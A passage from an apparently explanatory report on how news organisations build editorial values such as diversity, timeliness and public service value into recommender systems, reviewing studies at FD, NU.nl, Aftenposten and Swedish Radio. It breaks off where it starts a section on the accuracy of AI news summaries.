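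*Action research at the BBC* describes workshops, one way to start, in which journalists mapped the parts of AI systems to editorial tasks and standards. They made pictures of familiar tools with unfamiliar abilities, such as a content management system with added AI, and used storyboards to discuss possible effects. The researchers found that this helped journalists become more discerning about AI. That may not lead to better recommenders unless journalists also help design them.

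### When the newsroom buys the system

In the examples so far, the data scientists mostly worked for the same organisation as the editors, but often they work for a different one. Dodds and colleagues expect most newsrooms to adopt off-the-shelf AI products from dominant American platform companies, with little ability to change them. Journalists at FD had already named reliance on such products as one way they might lose control over how to apply their professional standards.

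A newsroom that buys a system keeps some control over it. One organisation in the study by Kareem and colleagues used an "out of the box" recommender that matched articles mainly by content. Its staff worked with editors to develop business rules for filtering and re-ranking the results, so they could remove an unsuitable recommendation or move a better one up. But these rules act only on the list that the supplier's system produces. If the system leaves an important council story off the list, re-ranking cannot move it up, and the newsroom may not be able to find out why it is missing.

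Language models give their suppliers influence over wording as well as selection. One engineer's organisation was very hesitant to use the word "genocide" about Gaza, and worried that a word it would not want to answer for might appear in a model's summary. The engineer accepted that the organisation was responsible for whatever the model wrote, and said it was easier to hold people accountable than a chatbot.

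When a newsroom buys a system, it makes much of the decision about values by choosing the product. That choice requires knowledge that newsrooms often lack. *Lost in translation*, a study based on interviews at 25 Dutch news organisations, found that investigative journalists were unsure how to select and use AI tools and stressed the tools' complexity. A buyer in that position can compare prices and watch a demonstration, but may not think to ask what the system optimises for.

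Bringing AI development in-house helps only if journalists take part. For *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 journalists, six AI technologists and three data annotators at five leading Chinese news organisations, and held three workshops. Outsourcing had worked for particular projects but limited the newsrooms' autonomy, so the organisations were hiring their own technologists. The organisations also ran lectures and workshops to help the professions understand each other. Yet journalists had no part in designing the tools, and technologists struggled to judge what journalists needed. The organisations also kept annotators, who label the training data for AI systems, out of meaningful collaboration. Leaving annotators out of editorial discussions is a mistake, because their decision to label an article "politics"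 or "crime" can affect where it appears.

A newsroom that buys its recommender could still borrow much of the BBC's procedure. Its editors could compile difficult items, score how the system handles them and refuse to launch until the results were good enough. They would need the supplier's permission to test the system before signing the contract, and access to its results afterwards. They would also need notice of updates, because a model changed after launch is no longer the one they approved.

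## How are editorial values written into a news recommender?

A recommender usually builds a reader's list in stages. It gathers candidate articles and ranks them by how likely the reader is to click, and some systems then re-rank them for another purpose. A newsroom can write editorial values into any of these stages, and may already have done so without noticing.

### From candidates to a finished list

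*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) describes a fairly typical recommender at Het Financieele Dagblad (FD), which considered only articles from the previous seven days. One box on the front page showed articles from the last 24 hours, while another showed older articles from the same week that the reader might have missed. Time limits like these reflect a judgement about how long an article remains news. The seven-day limit was absolute, so an eight-day-old investigation could not appear however well it suited a reader.

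Developers can also use the candidate stage to bring articles in. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) proposes selecting candidates for the range of perspectives they offer, before any ranking. Later stages can only work with the articles they receive, so if every candidate treats a rail strike as a nuisance to commuters, re-ranking cannot add the strikers' case.

FD's ranking model trained each night on the previous week's data, with the articles readers clicked as positive examples and those they saw but didn't click as negative ones. Its developers tried 60 features, such as an article's author, tags and length, and how these compared with what the reader usually read. They made a decision about values when they left out readers' demographics because of concerns about privacy and bias, but they still trained the model to predict clicks.

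The choice of model can have editorial effects too. In *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) recalls training several standard recommenders on the same Microsoft news data. One prioritised sport, and another almost always put articles on food and recipes in its top three. The Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet also found that models with similar performance recommended very different kinds of content. A team that picks a model on accuracy alone leaves the kind of content it recommends to chance.

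Most attempts to add diversity come after ranking, as Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) note in *D-RDW*. Newsrooms have roughly four ways to influence the list:

- A business rule, such as the expiry time for weather stories, fixes an outcome.
- An editor-assigned score supplies something the model cannot learn from clicks, such as a story's importance. Swedish Radio's journalists, for instance, label stories for the public service goals they meet.
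- Weighted re-ranking combines a score of this kind with the reader's predicted interest, so that a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other.
- A target distribution sets the make-up of the whole list, such as three stories in every 20 that mention an opposition party.

The same value can take several of these forms. The people Kareem and colleagues interviewed variously treated diversity as a business rule, a criterion for evaluation and a core objective. One interviewee linked a lack of diversity to news fatigue, saying that too many articles about wars might make people visit less often. That worry gives an organisation a commercial reason to pursue diversity, which probably makes it more likely to build diversity into its recommender.

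### The experiments at Het Financieele Dagblad

Before changing FD's recommender, Lu and colleagues compared it with the editors' own choices. Over a month, they set the top five recommendations for each of 115 readers against the five articles that editors were highlighting on the front page. One measure was intra-list diversity, the average difference between all pairs of articles in a list:

diversity = sum of (1 − similarity) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

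Either the recommendations or the editors' choices could count as more diverse, depending on how the articles are compared. The researchers compared the articles in each list in pairs, of which a list of five has ten. When they compared by newspaper section, the recommendations scored 0.74 for diversity and the editors' choices 0.60. When they compared by author, the editors' choices scored higher, at 0.93 against 0.87, because the model relied heavily on which authors a reader already liked.

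Coverage, the share of the day's articles that a list included, also depended on whether it was measured for one reader or for all of them. The editors' five places, which they updated about 12 times a day, covered 30% of what FD published. One reader's recommended top five covered only 12%, but the top fives of all 115 readers together covered 77%.

Readers also clicked on a wider mix of sections and authors in August than in July, the month before the recommender was introduced. Lu and colleagues conclude that the recommender steered them towards more diverse reading. But the study had no comparison group, so a change in the news between the two months could also explain the difference.

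To choose a value to add in the second experiment, FD's developers, data scientists and journalists held discussions that followed up on the interviews by Bastian and colleagues, in which FD had taken part. They identified two values that were important and technically feasible: timely content and the ability to surprise readers. They tested only timeliness, which they called dynamism, because it was feasible and carried little risk of giving readers bad recommendations. It required only each article's publication time. Diversity and coverage would have required information about all the candidate articles or about other readers, and fetching this would have slowed down the page.

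The new ranking combined two scores:

score = λS + (1 − λ)Dyn

Dyn = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + t))

S is the model's confidence that the reader will click on the article. t is the number of hours from the start of the study to the article's publication, so newer articles get a higher Dyn. The weight λ balances the two scores. Lu and colleagues chose 0.5, which had worked best on past data.

The preference for new articles fades because t counts forward from the start of the study instead of back from the present. The calculation below uses natural logarithms.

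| Day of the study | Older article | Newer article | Advantage of the newer article in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | Hour 1, Dyn = 0.41 | Hour 24, Dyn = 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Day ten | Hour 72, Dyn = 0.81 | Hour 240, Dyn = 0.85 | 0.02 |

On day one, an article that was 23 hours newer could outrank one whose predicted interest was up to 0.35 higher, but on day ten even a full week's difference in age could offset a gap of only about 0.035. If FD had kept the formula for a year, a week's difference would have added about 0.0001 to the score, and the recommender would in effect have stopped favouring fresh news. The formula is also undefined for articles published more than an hour before the study began, because it would take the logarithm of a negative number. Measuring each article's age at the moment of ranking would solve both problems.

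The A/B test ran from 25 November to 4 December 2019. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 readers to the old ranking or the new one, and measured dynamism as the share of articles in a list that were not in its previous version. Dynamism was already high under the old ranking and rose from 0.946 to 0.980 under the new one, so the share of articles carried over fell from 5.4% to 2.0%. Serendipity and intra-list diversity also rose slightly.

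To see whether this made the recommendations less accurate, the researchers measured normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is 1 when all the articles a reader clicked are at the top of the list and lower when they are further down. The score rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in the box of recent news. It fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in the box of missed articles, and from 0.498 to 0.474 on a page that listed every recommendation. None of these differences was statistically significant.

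That is encouraging, but it does not rule out a small loss, especially since the score fell in two of three places. The participants were long-term readers who had volunteered, and FD was testing other changes to its front page at the same time. Lu and colleagues describe the result as steering readers towards more dynamic reading, but they calculated dynamism from the lists, not from what people read. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that FD could offer fresher lists that matched readers' clicks about as well as before.

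It also gives a reason to be careful with tests on past data. In the first study, the recommender scored an NDCG of 0.71 offline and around 0.5 in live use. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different readers and months, and the offline test pooled clicks from across the website. But FD, like many teams, chose λ using offline data, and the setting that looks best offline may not be best for live readers.

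### Diversity with a purpose

Intra-list diversity is popular partly because it works for films and songs as well as news. As Vrijenhoek points out, the formula does not specify what makes two items different or how much difference is right, and it doesn't account for anything outside the current list. A list containing a football result, a recipe, a celebrity wedding, a car review and a weather forecast would score high on topic diversity but would not make readers better prepared to vote. Five articles on a planned wind farm, by residents, fishermen, ecologists, the developer and the council, would score low because they share a topic.

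Normative diversity is diversity judged by a stated view of what democracy needs from the news. The legal scholar Natali Helberger had applied four models of democracy to recommenders. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues (2020) turn these models into software requirements.

| Model | What the recommender is for | How much space each viewpoint gets | Other requirements |
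|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Helping readers pursue their own interests | No set share | Topics and style that suit the reader |
| Participatory | Preparing citizens to play an active part in society | A share that reflects its prevalence | The same topics for everyone, at a suitable level of difficulty |
| Deliberative | Bringing different opinions into a shared debate | An equal share | An impartial, rational tone |
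| Critical | Giving a platform to people who would otherwise go unheard | The inverse of its usual share | Emotional and provocative writing |

The models differ on basic points. Under the liberal model, people may read mainly celebrity news and watch cat videos if they want to, whereas under the participatory model citizens need to take an interest in politics. Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not rank the models and leave the choice to each media company, which at least means that someone has to make it openly.

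They also propose five metrics. Calibration compares recommendations with the reader's history, in topic and difficulty. Fragmentation measures how much the news events shown to different readers differ. Activation measures the emotional strength of the articles, Representation measures the balance of viewpoints, and Alternative Voices measures the presence of people from minority groups.

The original metrics had different scales, and most of them ignored an article's position in the list. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) dealt with both problems in *RADio*. Each metric now compares two distributions, Q for the recommended list and P for its context, such as the reader's history or all the available articles. The preferred measure of the gap between them is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

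distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Before calculating it, the researchers weight each recommended article by 1 divided by its rank, because readers are less likely to notice items further down.

Suppose a newspaper's available political articles quote the government 80% of the time and the opposition 20%. A reader gets four of them, with the government in the first two and the opposition in the last two. By a simple count the list is balanced. The rank weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, however, so the government gets 72% of the weight and the opposition 28%. The distance from each possible target is then:

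- 0.08 from the participatory target of 80% government and 20% opposition
- 0.19 from the deliberative target of 50% each
- 0.45 from the critical target of 20% government and 80% opposition

If the opposition's articles moved to the top, the first and last figures would swap and the middle one would stay the same. The newspaper has to choose a model before it can use the calculation to tell which order is better.

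Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the metrics on six recommenders, using records of what a million people read on Microsoft's news site in late 2019. Random selection scored highest on every metric, so a developer who assumed that more divergence was always better would choose articles at random. The four neural models, which learn readers' tastes from their clicks, matched readers' usual topics more closely, with distances of 0.57 to 0.58, compared with 0.66 for random selection.

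The formulas are sounder than some of the data they use. To find minority voices, the researchers looked for people named in an article who had no Wikipedia page. This method would count a retired banker complaining about parking as a minority voice but exclude a famous disability rights campaigner. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this approach largely oversimplified. To identify viewpoints, the researchers checked which politicians and parties an article mentioned, so an article attacking a party may look identical to one praising it.

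### Choosing articles to meet a target

RADio measures a list after a recommender has produced it. Li and colleagues build the target into the selection with an algorithm called diversity-driven random walks, or D-RDW. It starts with a network linking readers to the articles they clicked. A walk goes from a reader to an article they read, then to someone else who read it, then to another article that person read. The more likely the walks are to reach an article, the more it probably interests the first reader. New articles have no clicks, so the developers link them to the readers of the three most similar older articles.

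The algorithm then looks for a set of 20 articles that meets all the targets and, by default, has the highest total probability from the walks. If there is no such set, it tries 19 articles, then 18, and so on, and fills the remaining places at random. Editors can replace the probability with another quantity, such as recency. They can also understand the targets without knowing how the rest of the algorithm works, which is an advantage over a weight like λ.

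Li and colleagues tested the method on data from Ekstra Bladet, with targets based on the deliberative model.

| Parties the article mentions | Target share of each list | Share of available articles |
|---|---|---|
| Government or its supporting parties | 15% | 2.66% |
| Opposition | 15% | 0.88% |
| Both | 15% | 0.41% |
| Independent or foreign parties | 15% | 16.96% |
| None | 40% | 79.09% |

Three places in each list of 20 therefore go to articles that mention both sides. Only about 18 articles, or 0.41% of a pool of 4,400, are available to fill those places for the test's 15,339 readers. An editor might be happy to give those articles so much prominence, but would want to read them first. An article can also mention a party without presenting its views.

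A second target concerned sentiment. Software rated each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and 40% of each list had to come from the two ends of the scale, although only 12% of the available articles did. Whether this suits a deliberative recommender is debatable, because *Recommenders with a mission* calls for both a diversity of emotions and a preference for a rational tone, and Li and colleagues set a numerical target only for the diversity of emotions.

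D-RDW met its targets for parties and sentiment as closely as possible. So did three neural models when the researchers added a re-ranking step with the same targets, which suggests that the results came mostly from the targets and that the random walks weren't needed to meet them. However, the walks used less than 1% of the energy that the neural models needed for training.

The effect on clicks is less clear. The researchers report AUC, the probability that a model scores an article the reader clicked above one they did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. D-RDW got 0.554 and the neural models 0.549 to 0.564, so none of them predicted clicks well. These figures are also based on the scores before the targets changed the selection, so they do not show how readers would respond to a list in which 60% of the articles mention political parties, at a tabloid where 79% of articles mention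 none.

*Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) describes a lightweight way for publishers to move recommendations towards platform-wide targets while trying to preserve personalisation. The paper tests the method on past data from Ekstra Bladet and leaves live deployment for future work.

### Re-ranking by media frames

Party names are a crude guide to perspective, and some researchers use frames instead. A frame is the angle from which an article presents its subject. An article about immigration might treat it as a matter of jobs, crime or fairness, for example. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) used a language model to assign each article one main frame from a list of 15. They then ranked articles with this formula:

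score = match with the reader's interests + λ × similarity to the frames the reader usually sees

Here λ can be negative, which moves articles with unfamiliar frames up the list. In tests on past data, changing λ from 0 to −1 reduced AUC from 0.781 to 0.668 for a Brazilian publisher and from 0.614 to 0.563 for Denmark's Ekstra Bladet. Changing it to only −0.4 reduced AUC by much less, about 0.03 for the Brazilian publisher and 0.02 for Ekstra Bladet.

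The benefits also differed. At the strongest setting, Brazilian readers got an average of 1.8 frames that were new to them, and Danish readers only 0.2. The Danish readers had already met 11.8 of the 15 frames on average, compared with 3.8 for the Brazilians. Before building anything, a publisher could check how many frames its readers already see. If they see most of them, the publisher would lose clicks for very little gain.

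The labels are a bigger problem because the classifier that assigned them was often wrong. It was trained on American news and was right 67% of the time on American articles and 53% on Portuguese ones. It did particularly badly on morality, fairness and quality of life, yet it assigned one of these three frames to more than half of the Danish articles and labelled only 0.27% of them political. Some of the measured diversity may therefore come from the classifier's mistakes.

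Even with correct labels, a search for an unfamiliar frame may turn up a different subject, because frames partly depend on topic. Someone who has been reading about the cost of a new hospital might get a crime story instead of an article on what the hospital would mean for patients. Dattawad and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest testing whether the system can vary the frame while keeping the topic the same.

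### Scoring public value

Editors could avoid some of these proxies by rating articles directly, but they seldom have time to rate them all. A news exchange run by European public broadcasters takes in about 2,000 stories a day. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025), who work for the European Broadcasting Union, tested whether language models could do the rating. Twenty-seven editors and eight language models scored 30 articles on four criteria that senior editors had chosen: in-depth analysis, diversity, relevance across borders and a forward-looking approach.

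The editors could keep their definitions short because they trusted colleagues to fill in the gaps. The models needed longer instructions with examples, so the project team tried to extend the original criteria without reinterpreting them. Each model wrote its reasons before giving a score, so an editor could see why an article scored well.

The two best models each picked four of the editors' top five articles. This is a good result, since random picks would match fewer than one on average, but three of the eight models matched only two. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, and current models might do better. However, the test used only thirty articles, and the editors' top five came from averages that hid large differences between editors. One editor's diversity scores averaged 0.18 and another's averaged 3.2, so a model can agree with the panel's average and still disagree with the editor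 on duty.

The public could do the scoring instead. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses an app to ask thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender, according to Meese and Herbertson (2025) in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*. The poll misses anyone who chose not to watch. Meese and Herbertson therefore propose a nationally representative survey in Australia that would ask people to rate a sample of articles for personal and public interest. Software would then estimate scores for the remaining articles.

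They published their plan before reaching the survey stage. Its weak point may be the estimates, which would draw on features of the headline such as how well known the people in it are, how emotional the wording is and how much it resembles clickbait. A careful report on water pricing and a careless one could have similar headlines. Unlike the other methods, this approach would give citizens a say, but they would judge how important a story seems, not whether it is accurate or fair.

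### Values that researchers propose but do not measure

The studies above at least try to measure the values they add. That has not been the norm, according to Bauer and colleagues' review of 183 papers on news recommenders. They found 40 different values, but the papers mostly judged their systems by how well they predicted clicks, and prediction accuracy and closely related measures appeared 115 times. Diversity was the most popular value, addressed by 34 of the papers that developed algorithms, but only 11 papers in the whole review used the standard measure of how similar the items in a list are. Offline evaluation was also far more common than tests on live users (73 cases against 18).

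Researchers' choices of values resemble FD's choice of dynamism. Recency appeared 39 times and location 19 times, and software can often read both from an article's data. Objectivity and fairness appeared six times each, accountability five times and credibility twice. Bauer and colleagues suggest that more abstract values may get less attention because software can't read them from the data as easily, and they ask whether diversity has received so much because it is fairly easy to implement.

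Their search ended in April 2022, a few months before RADio appeared. Li and Dattawad, each with co-authors, have since reported RADio's metrics alongside accuracy. None of the recommenders described here has a measure of fairness to the people in a story. A developer could add a "fairness" term to a ranking formula, show that click prediction stayed accurate, and still not know whether the recommendations had become fairer.

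## Do editorial values hold once a recommender is live?

Researchers tested most of the methods above on records of past clicks. Such tests cannot show how readers respond to a new list, or whether editors tolerate the system that produces it. Finding out requires studying a recommender in daily use, as researchers have done at the Dutch news site NU.nl, the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten and Swedish Radio.

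Once a recommender is live, an editorial value may hold, so that the audience gets what the editors intended. Alternatively, the metric used as a proxy for the value may improve while the value itself does not, or without anyone checking whether it does. The system may also change the journalism itself, because reporters start to produce whatever it rewards.

### Less repetition at NU.nl

On NU.nl, a free news site, editors choose the first eight stories on the homepage, and a recommender picks the next five, another five further down and the 20 on the app's "For you" page. The recommender looks for articles whose text resembles what the reader has read before. The editors worried that this would narrow the range of topics people saw, so *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) compared three ways of widening it.

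The simplest method, interleaving, takes the best-matching article from each topic in turn. NU.nl has only six topics, and one of them consists of games and other interactive content, so filling five places this way often meant including topics that did not interest the reader. The other two methods ignore topic labels. They start with twice as many articles as the list needs and repeatedly remove the one whose text is most similar to the rest, until the list is the right length. If six of ten candidates cover the same football match, most of the five removals will probably come from those six. One method compares the articles' words, giving more weight to rare ones (TF-IDF). The other uses BERT, a language model that turns each article into 512 numbers, with similar numbers for articles with similar meanings.

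For two weeks in January 2025, NU.nl randomly divided its users into four equal groups, one for each method and one with no diversification.

| Method | Average similarity of articles in a list | Most common number of topics in the top five | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 0.17 | 2 | 11.61% |
| Interleaving | 0.16 | 5 | 10.74% |
| Removing similar articles (TF-IDF) | 0.13 | 2 | 11.62% |
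| Removing similar articles (BERT) | 0.11 | 3 | 11.91% |

The BERT version had the least repetitive lists and the highest click-through rate, so a site can make its recommendations more diverse without losing clicks. But interleaving, which most broadened the range of topics the editors had been worried about, lowered the click-through rate by almost 0.9 percentage points. If NU.nl had tested only interleaving, the results would have looked like evidence that more diversity means fewer clicks.

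The similarity scores make the BERT version look better than it is, because the researchers calculated them from the same numbers it uses to choose articles. Verachtert and colleagues therefore treat those scores as a check that the methods worked and judge success by clicks. The change in subject matter is easier to interpret. Readers got much less football, and the methods that removed similar articles showed them more world, domestic and economic news, which the editors would probably welcome.

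Readers did not report more variety, however. In March 2025 NU.nl gave everyone the BERT version for one week and undiversified lists the next. A pop-up on the "For you" page asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the list was relevant to them and offered "a rich variety". Relevance averaged 3.69 with the BERT version and 3.38 without it. Variety averaged 3.48 with it and 3.67 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence is weak because the two weeks had different news and only 182 and 184 of the about 11,000 people asked each week replied. Verachtert and colleagues suggest that readers notice a change of topic more than a difference between two articles on the same topic.

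At NU.nl, the lists became less repetitive, which is a proxy for diversity, but nobody measured whether they contained a wider range of views. The method could even narrow that range by treating two opposing opinion pieces on the same bill as near-duplicates and removing one.

### A little personalisation at Aftenposten

Editors at Aftenposten place the first four articles on the front page by hand, along with three or four others further down. They also decide which articles the ranking software can choose from for most of the remaining places. Until late 2023 the software ranked those articles in the same way for everyone. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, report what happened when the newspaper added a personal element:

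score = 0.4 × popularity + 0.2 × recency + 0.2 × front-page performance + 0.2 × predicted interest

Each part runs from 0 to 100. Recency includes a news value that journalists set when they publish, and front-page performance is the article's recent click-through rate. Only predicted interest differs between readers, so two people's scores for the same article can differ by at most 20 points. A team that included a deputy manager from the news desk chose the weights. They kept the weight on predicted interest low because readers might otherwise miss major news outside their usual interests.

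The A/B test ran from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, with about 58,000 paying subscribers who read on their phones. Click-through rate rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, an increase of almost 15%. But the average reader clicked on only about 1% more articles (11.9 instead of 11.8) and saw 12% fewer (19.8 instead of 22.5). About nine-tenths of the rise came from readers seeing fewer articles.

Holzleitner and colleagues take this to mean that readers found relevant articles with less scrolling, and they may be right. Readers spent slightly longer on each article they opened, and the share of clicks they abandoned almost at once stayed at 1.5%, so the new ranking was probably not promoting clickbait. But readers who scroll less also see fewer headlines, which are another way they get information.

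The extra clicks may also have replaced clicks on articles that editors placed by hand. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an earlier Google News experiment in which better recommendations got 30% more clicks, but the homepage as a whole got no more than before. Their analysis of Aftenposten leaves out the hand-placed articles, so it cannot rule out a similar shift.

The study goes further than most in measuring what it calls journalistic values, namely diversity, coverage and popularity.

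| Measure | Old ranking | With personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of articles shown across sections (Gini index) | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Unevenness of clicks across sections (Gini index) | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Different articles shown per day | 142 | 245 |
| Share of those articles that got at least one click | 90% | 94% |
| Share of a reader's clicks that went to popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

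The Gini index is 0 when every section gets an equal share and close to 1 when one section gets nearly everything. All five measures moved in the direction the newspaper wanted. The largest change was in the number of different articles shown, which suggests that personalisation showed readers many stories they would otherwise have been unlikely to see. The changes in what people clicked were small.

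The study measures diversity and coverage across readers as a group. If half of them saw only politics and the other half only football, the two sections would still look balanced. The study therefore cannot show whether individual subscribers read more broadly, which an editor worried about filter bubbles would want to know. Holzleitner and colleagues expect readers to be better informed in the long run, but their figures do not establish that.

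The Gini index also treats all sections as equally important. Under the old ranking, local news from Oslo was the third most-shown section and politics the ninth. With personalisation, Oslo fell to eighth, politics dropped out of the top ten and football entered at tenth. Readers may not have lost much, because the editors' hand-placed stories probably included the main political news. Still, an editor who saw only the improved Gini index would not have known that these sections had moved.

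Aftenposten kept the personalised ranking after the test, so the newspaper evidently found the results acceptable. It is unclear whether the effects last, because the test covered only about a month, including Christmas. Nobody has yet measured whether personalisation affects how many subscribers cancel. The tests at Aftenposten and NU.nl also did not measure accuracy or fairness, so an article from a little-read section would have counted towards diversity even if it contained a false accusation.

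### Editors' ratings at Swedish Radio

Swedish Radio took a different approach and had editors supply the ranking data. Its reporters file each story as an audio clip of a minute or two, which appears in playlists in the broadcaster's app and on its websites. Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, describes the system from the inside, as the broadcaster's head of digital news development. Before publication, an editor rates each clip in three ways:

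- **Size** is extraordinary, large, standard or light. An exclusive or a socially important story that concerns many people counts as large.
- **Public service value** depends on several questions. Does the story come from a community that Swedish Radio rarely covers? Does it include the people affected? Was the reporter on location? Does it convey strong emotions, tell its story well in sound, or come from contact with listeners?
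- **Lifespan** is short, standard or long. Traffic news gets a short one and an investigation a long one.

The software turns these ratings into a score that sets the clip's position, and the score starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. In Zachrison's example, a major story with high public service value starts with 25 points and goes to the top. A couple of hours later, a new but fairly ordinary story overtakes it.

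Editors at Swedish Radio used to order about 40 playlists and websites by hand. In September 2020, its 26 local newsrooms began to leave the ordering to the software. The software was still in use in 2024, when the broadcaster was producing 360 clips a day, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Swedish Radio balances AI and journalism without falling for hype*. That is much better evidence of persistence than a test lasting a few weeks.

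But a system can stay in use without doing all that its designers intended. Zachrison reported early on that local desks rated most stories "standard". If every story gets the same ratings, the public service algorithm can only sort them by age, and it becomes a list of the latest news. The newsrooms could have filled in every rating field and still have stopped using the values in practice.

### How the ratings changed reporting

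The ratings affected how reporters worked before anything reached a playlist. Swedish Radio's own evaluation found that the system encouraged them to leave the office more often. Zachrison wanted discussion of public service values to start early in production because "you can't slap on an affected voice, like, five minutes before publishing", as he told Gartry (2024) in *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news*.

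Independent research supports the broadcaster's praise for its own project, which would be weak evidence alone. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026) draws on ethnographic observation at Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023. After the launch, reporters worked less at their desks and used sound more creatively to convey a sense of place and presence. The study attributes the main effects on the organisation more to the rating categories and the data they produced than to the sorting of clips. The categories made certain kinds of reporting more valued, and managers could use the data to keep checking for them and to step in.

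Whether this made the journalism better depends on how good the categories are. Suppose a region closes a maternity ward. One reporter goes to the hospital and records an ambulance, the rain and a distressed father. Another reads the region's accounts at her desk and discovers that the savings used to justify the decision do not exist. The first story scores well on public service value. The second might score nothing on it, though it could score highly for size and lifespan as an exclusive investigation. Neither story gets points for being accurate or including the region's reply. Swedish Radio presumably expects every story to meet those standards before anyone rates it, but the ranking does not enforce them.

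One value, closeness to the public, seems to have held and to have also changed the journalism. But reporters can produce a proxy for closeness without being close to the public. For example, a clip can sound as though it comes from within a community when the reporter spent ten minutes there.

Commercial habits also influenced Swedish Radio's newsroom, even though its ranking formula uses editors' classifications and leaves out clicks. Most commercial media automate their news largely with data on what the audience does. In the doctoral dissertation *Spellistejournalistik* ("playlist journalism"), Rolandsson (2023) found that Swedish Radio's managers encouraged reporters to make clips shorter, more to the point and richer in appealing background sounds because they saw digital listeners as easily distracted.

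Managers also found new uses for the ratings. *Managing Public Service* (Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby, 2022) describes how a project to sort news became a source of data for auditing the organisation's work and standardising how it judged stories. Nobody had planned these uses at the start. In Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*, Zachrison later presented standardisation as one of the system's purposes, arguing that 26 local stations could not have completely different ideas of what makes an important story.

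Common standards can make news judgement more consistent and easier to discuss. Zachrison says the ratings led to useful arguments, such as why an investigation that took months was rated only "standard". But common standards can also reduce local independence. The broadcaster let local desks set the ratings partly to avoid a bias towards the big cities, but an editor who knows that headquarters compares ratings may start to give the ratings headquarters expects.

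### How staff work around the ranking

Zachrison told Gartry that some digital staff at Swedish Radio saw the algorithm as a "straitjacket". Editors who wanted a story to be more visible sometimes pinned it to the top or changed its publication time. A clip's score falls with age, so a later publication time restores some of its lost points. Gartry does not say how often editors did either.

Pinning is ordinary editorial control and doesn't change the story's data. Changing the time is worse because it makes the record false, and if the app displays that time, listeners will think an old story is new. Editors also have an official way to move a story. Zachrison told Hamburg Media School that editors who disagree with the order can adjust the ratings, for example if a story turns out to be bigger than they first thought. The software cannot distinguish this from an editor raising the rating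 just to get the story to the top.

This matters because Swedish Radio wanted to use the ratings for more than ranking. One idea was to let listeners catch up on the most important stories from a period of their choice. If editors have adjusted ratings and times to get the running order they wanted, the archived ratings will partly reflect those preferences rather than the stories' importance. Holzleitner and colleagues warn of a related problem, journalists gaming metrics for short-term gains, and recommend regular monitoring. Workarounds could also be useful, since a list of pinned stories would show developers where editors disagree with the formula.

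A newsroom may also abandon its recommender. In *Designing What's News*, Hansen and Hartley studied a Danish regional news organisation they call MedieHuset, where editors struggled to build timeliness and local relevance into a personalisation algorithm. According to Gartry, their rules included an expiry time for each article and a minimum share of local news, such as half of a reader's recommendations. By 2024 the organisation had dropped the project except for a newsletter. Hartley blamed a lack of cooperation between departments and said that pages loaded so slowly that the site had empty boxes.

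### Do only click-friendly values survive?

Modest personalisation can plausibly serve both readers and editors. Five versions of the same football story are bad for both, so removing four of them can increase both diversity and clicks. Aftenposten showed readers a much larger share of its output by giving personal interest a fifth of the weight. Recommending better articles may also pay. Holzleitner and colleagues cite research on a Japanese news app in which poor articles often attracted many clicks but readers were less likely to finish them. When the app recommended only articles classed as high quality, its advertisements got more clicks and sales.

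A sceptic would reply that these values were likely to survive anyway. NU.nl's researchers judged their methods by click-through rate, and interleaving, the method that most increased the range of topics, had the lowest rate. The BBC also measures its live recommenders by clicks, and Het Financieele Dagblad chose to test timeliness partly because it carried little risk of bad recommendations. Where business goals come first, as at the platform van Es and Nguyen studied, a value that reduces clicks may never be tested live, or may look like a failure if it is. Company staff co-wrote the NU.nl and Aftenposten studies, and companies have less reason to publish disappointing results. NU.nl did, however, publish the poor result for interleaving.

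The sceptic is probably right about most recommenders but not about news sites as a whole. Swedish Radio has ranked news for years by ratings that do not depend on clicks, though this is easier for a public broadcaster. Commercial publishers protect some unpopular values by leaving certain choices to editors instead of the algorithm. Canada's The Globe and Mail automates almost all of its homepage but leaves the top three places to editors. Sonali Verma, who used to lead the site's personalisation, said of the stories in those places, "We don't care if you like them or not". NU.nl and Aftenposten also reserve their top places for stories chosen by editors. All three publishers accept that some of these stories may get fewer clicks than others would, but they have not built that willingness into their recommenders.

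## How much accuracy survives when AI summarises or rewrites news?

A tool that summarises or rewrites news can turn an accurate article into an inaccurate one, whereas a recommender can make a good article harder to find but leaves its text unchanged. Researchers usually test summarising and rewriting tools for faithfulness, which means that the output contains only claims its source supports. A faithful summary can still be inaccurate, because if the article gives the wrong date for a meeting, the summary repeats it.

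### Four kinds of error

Suppose a local paper publishes this five-sentence item:

1. Eleven children at Marsh Lane Primary School fell ill after lunch on Tuesday.
2. The council's health team said undercooked chicken may have been the cause, but it is still waiting for test results.
3. One parent said the kitchen had been dirty for months.
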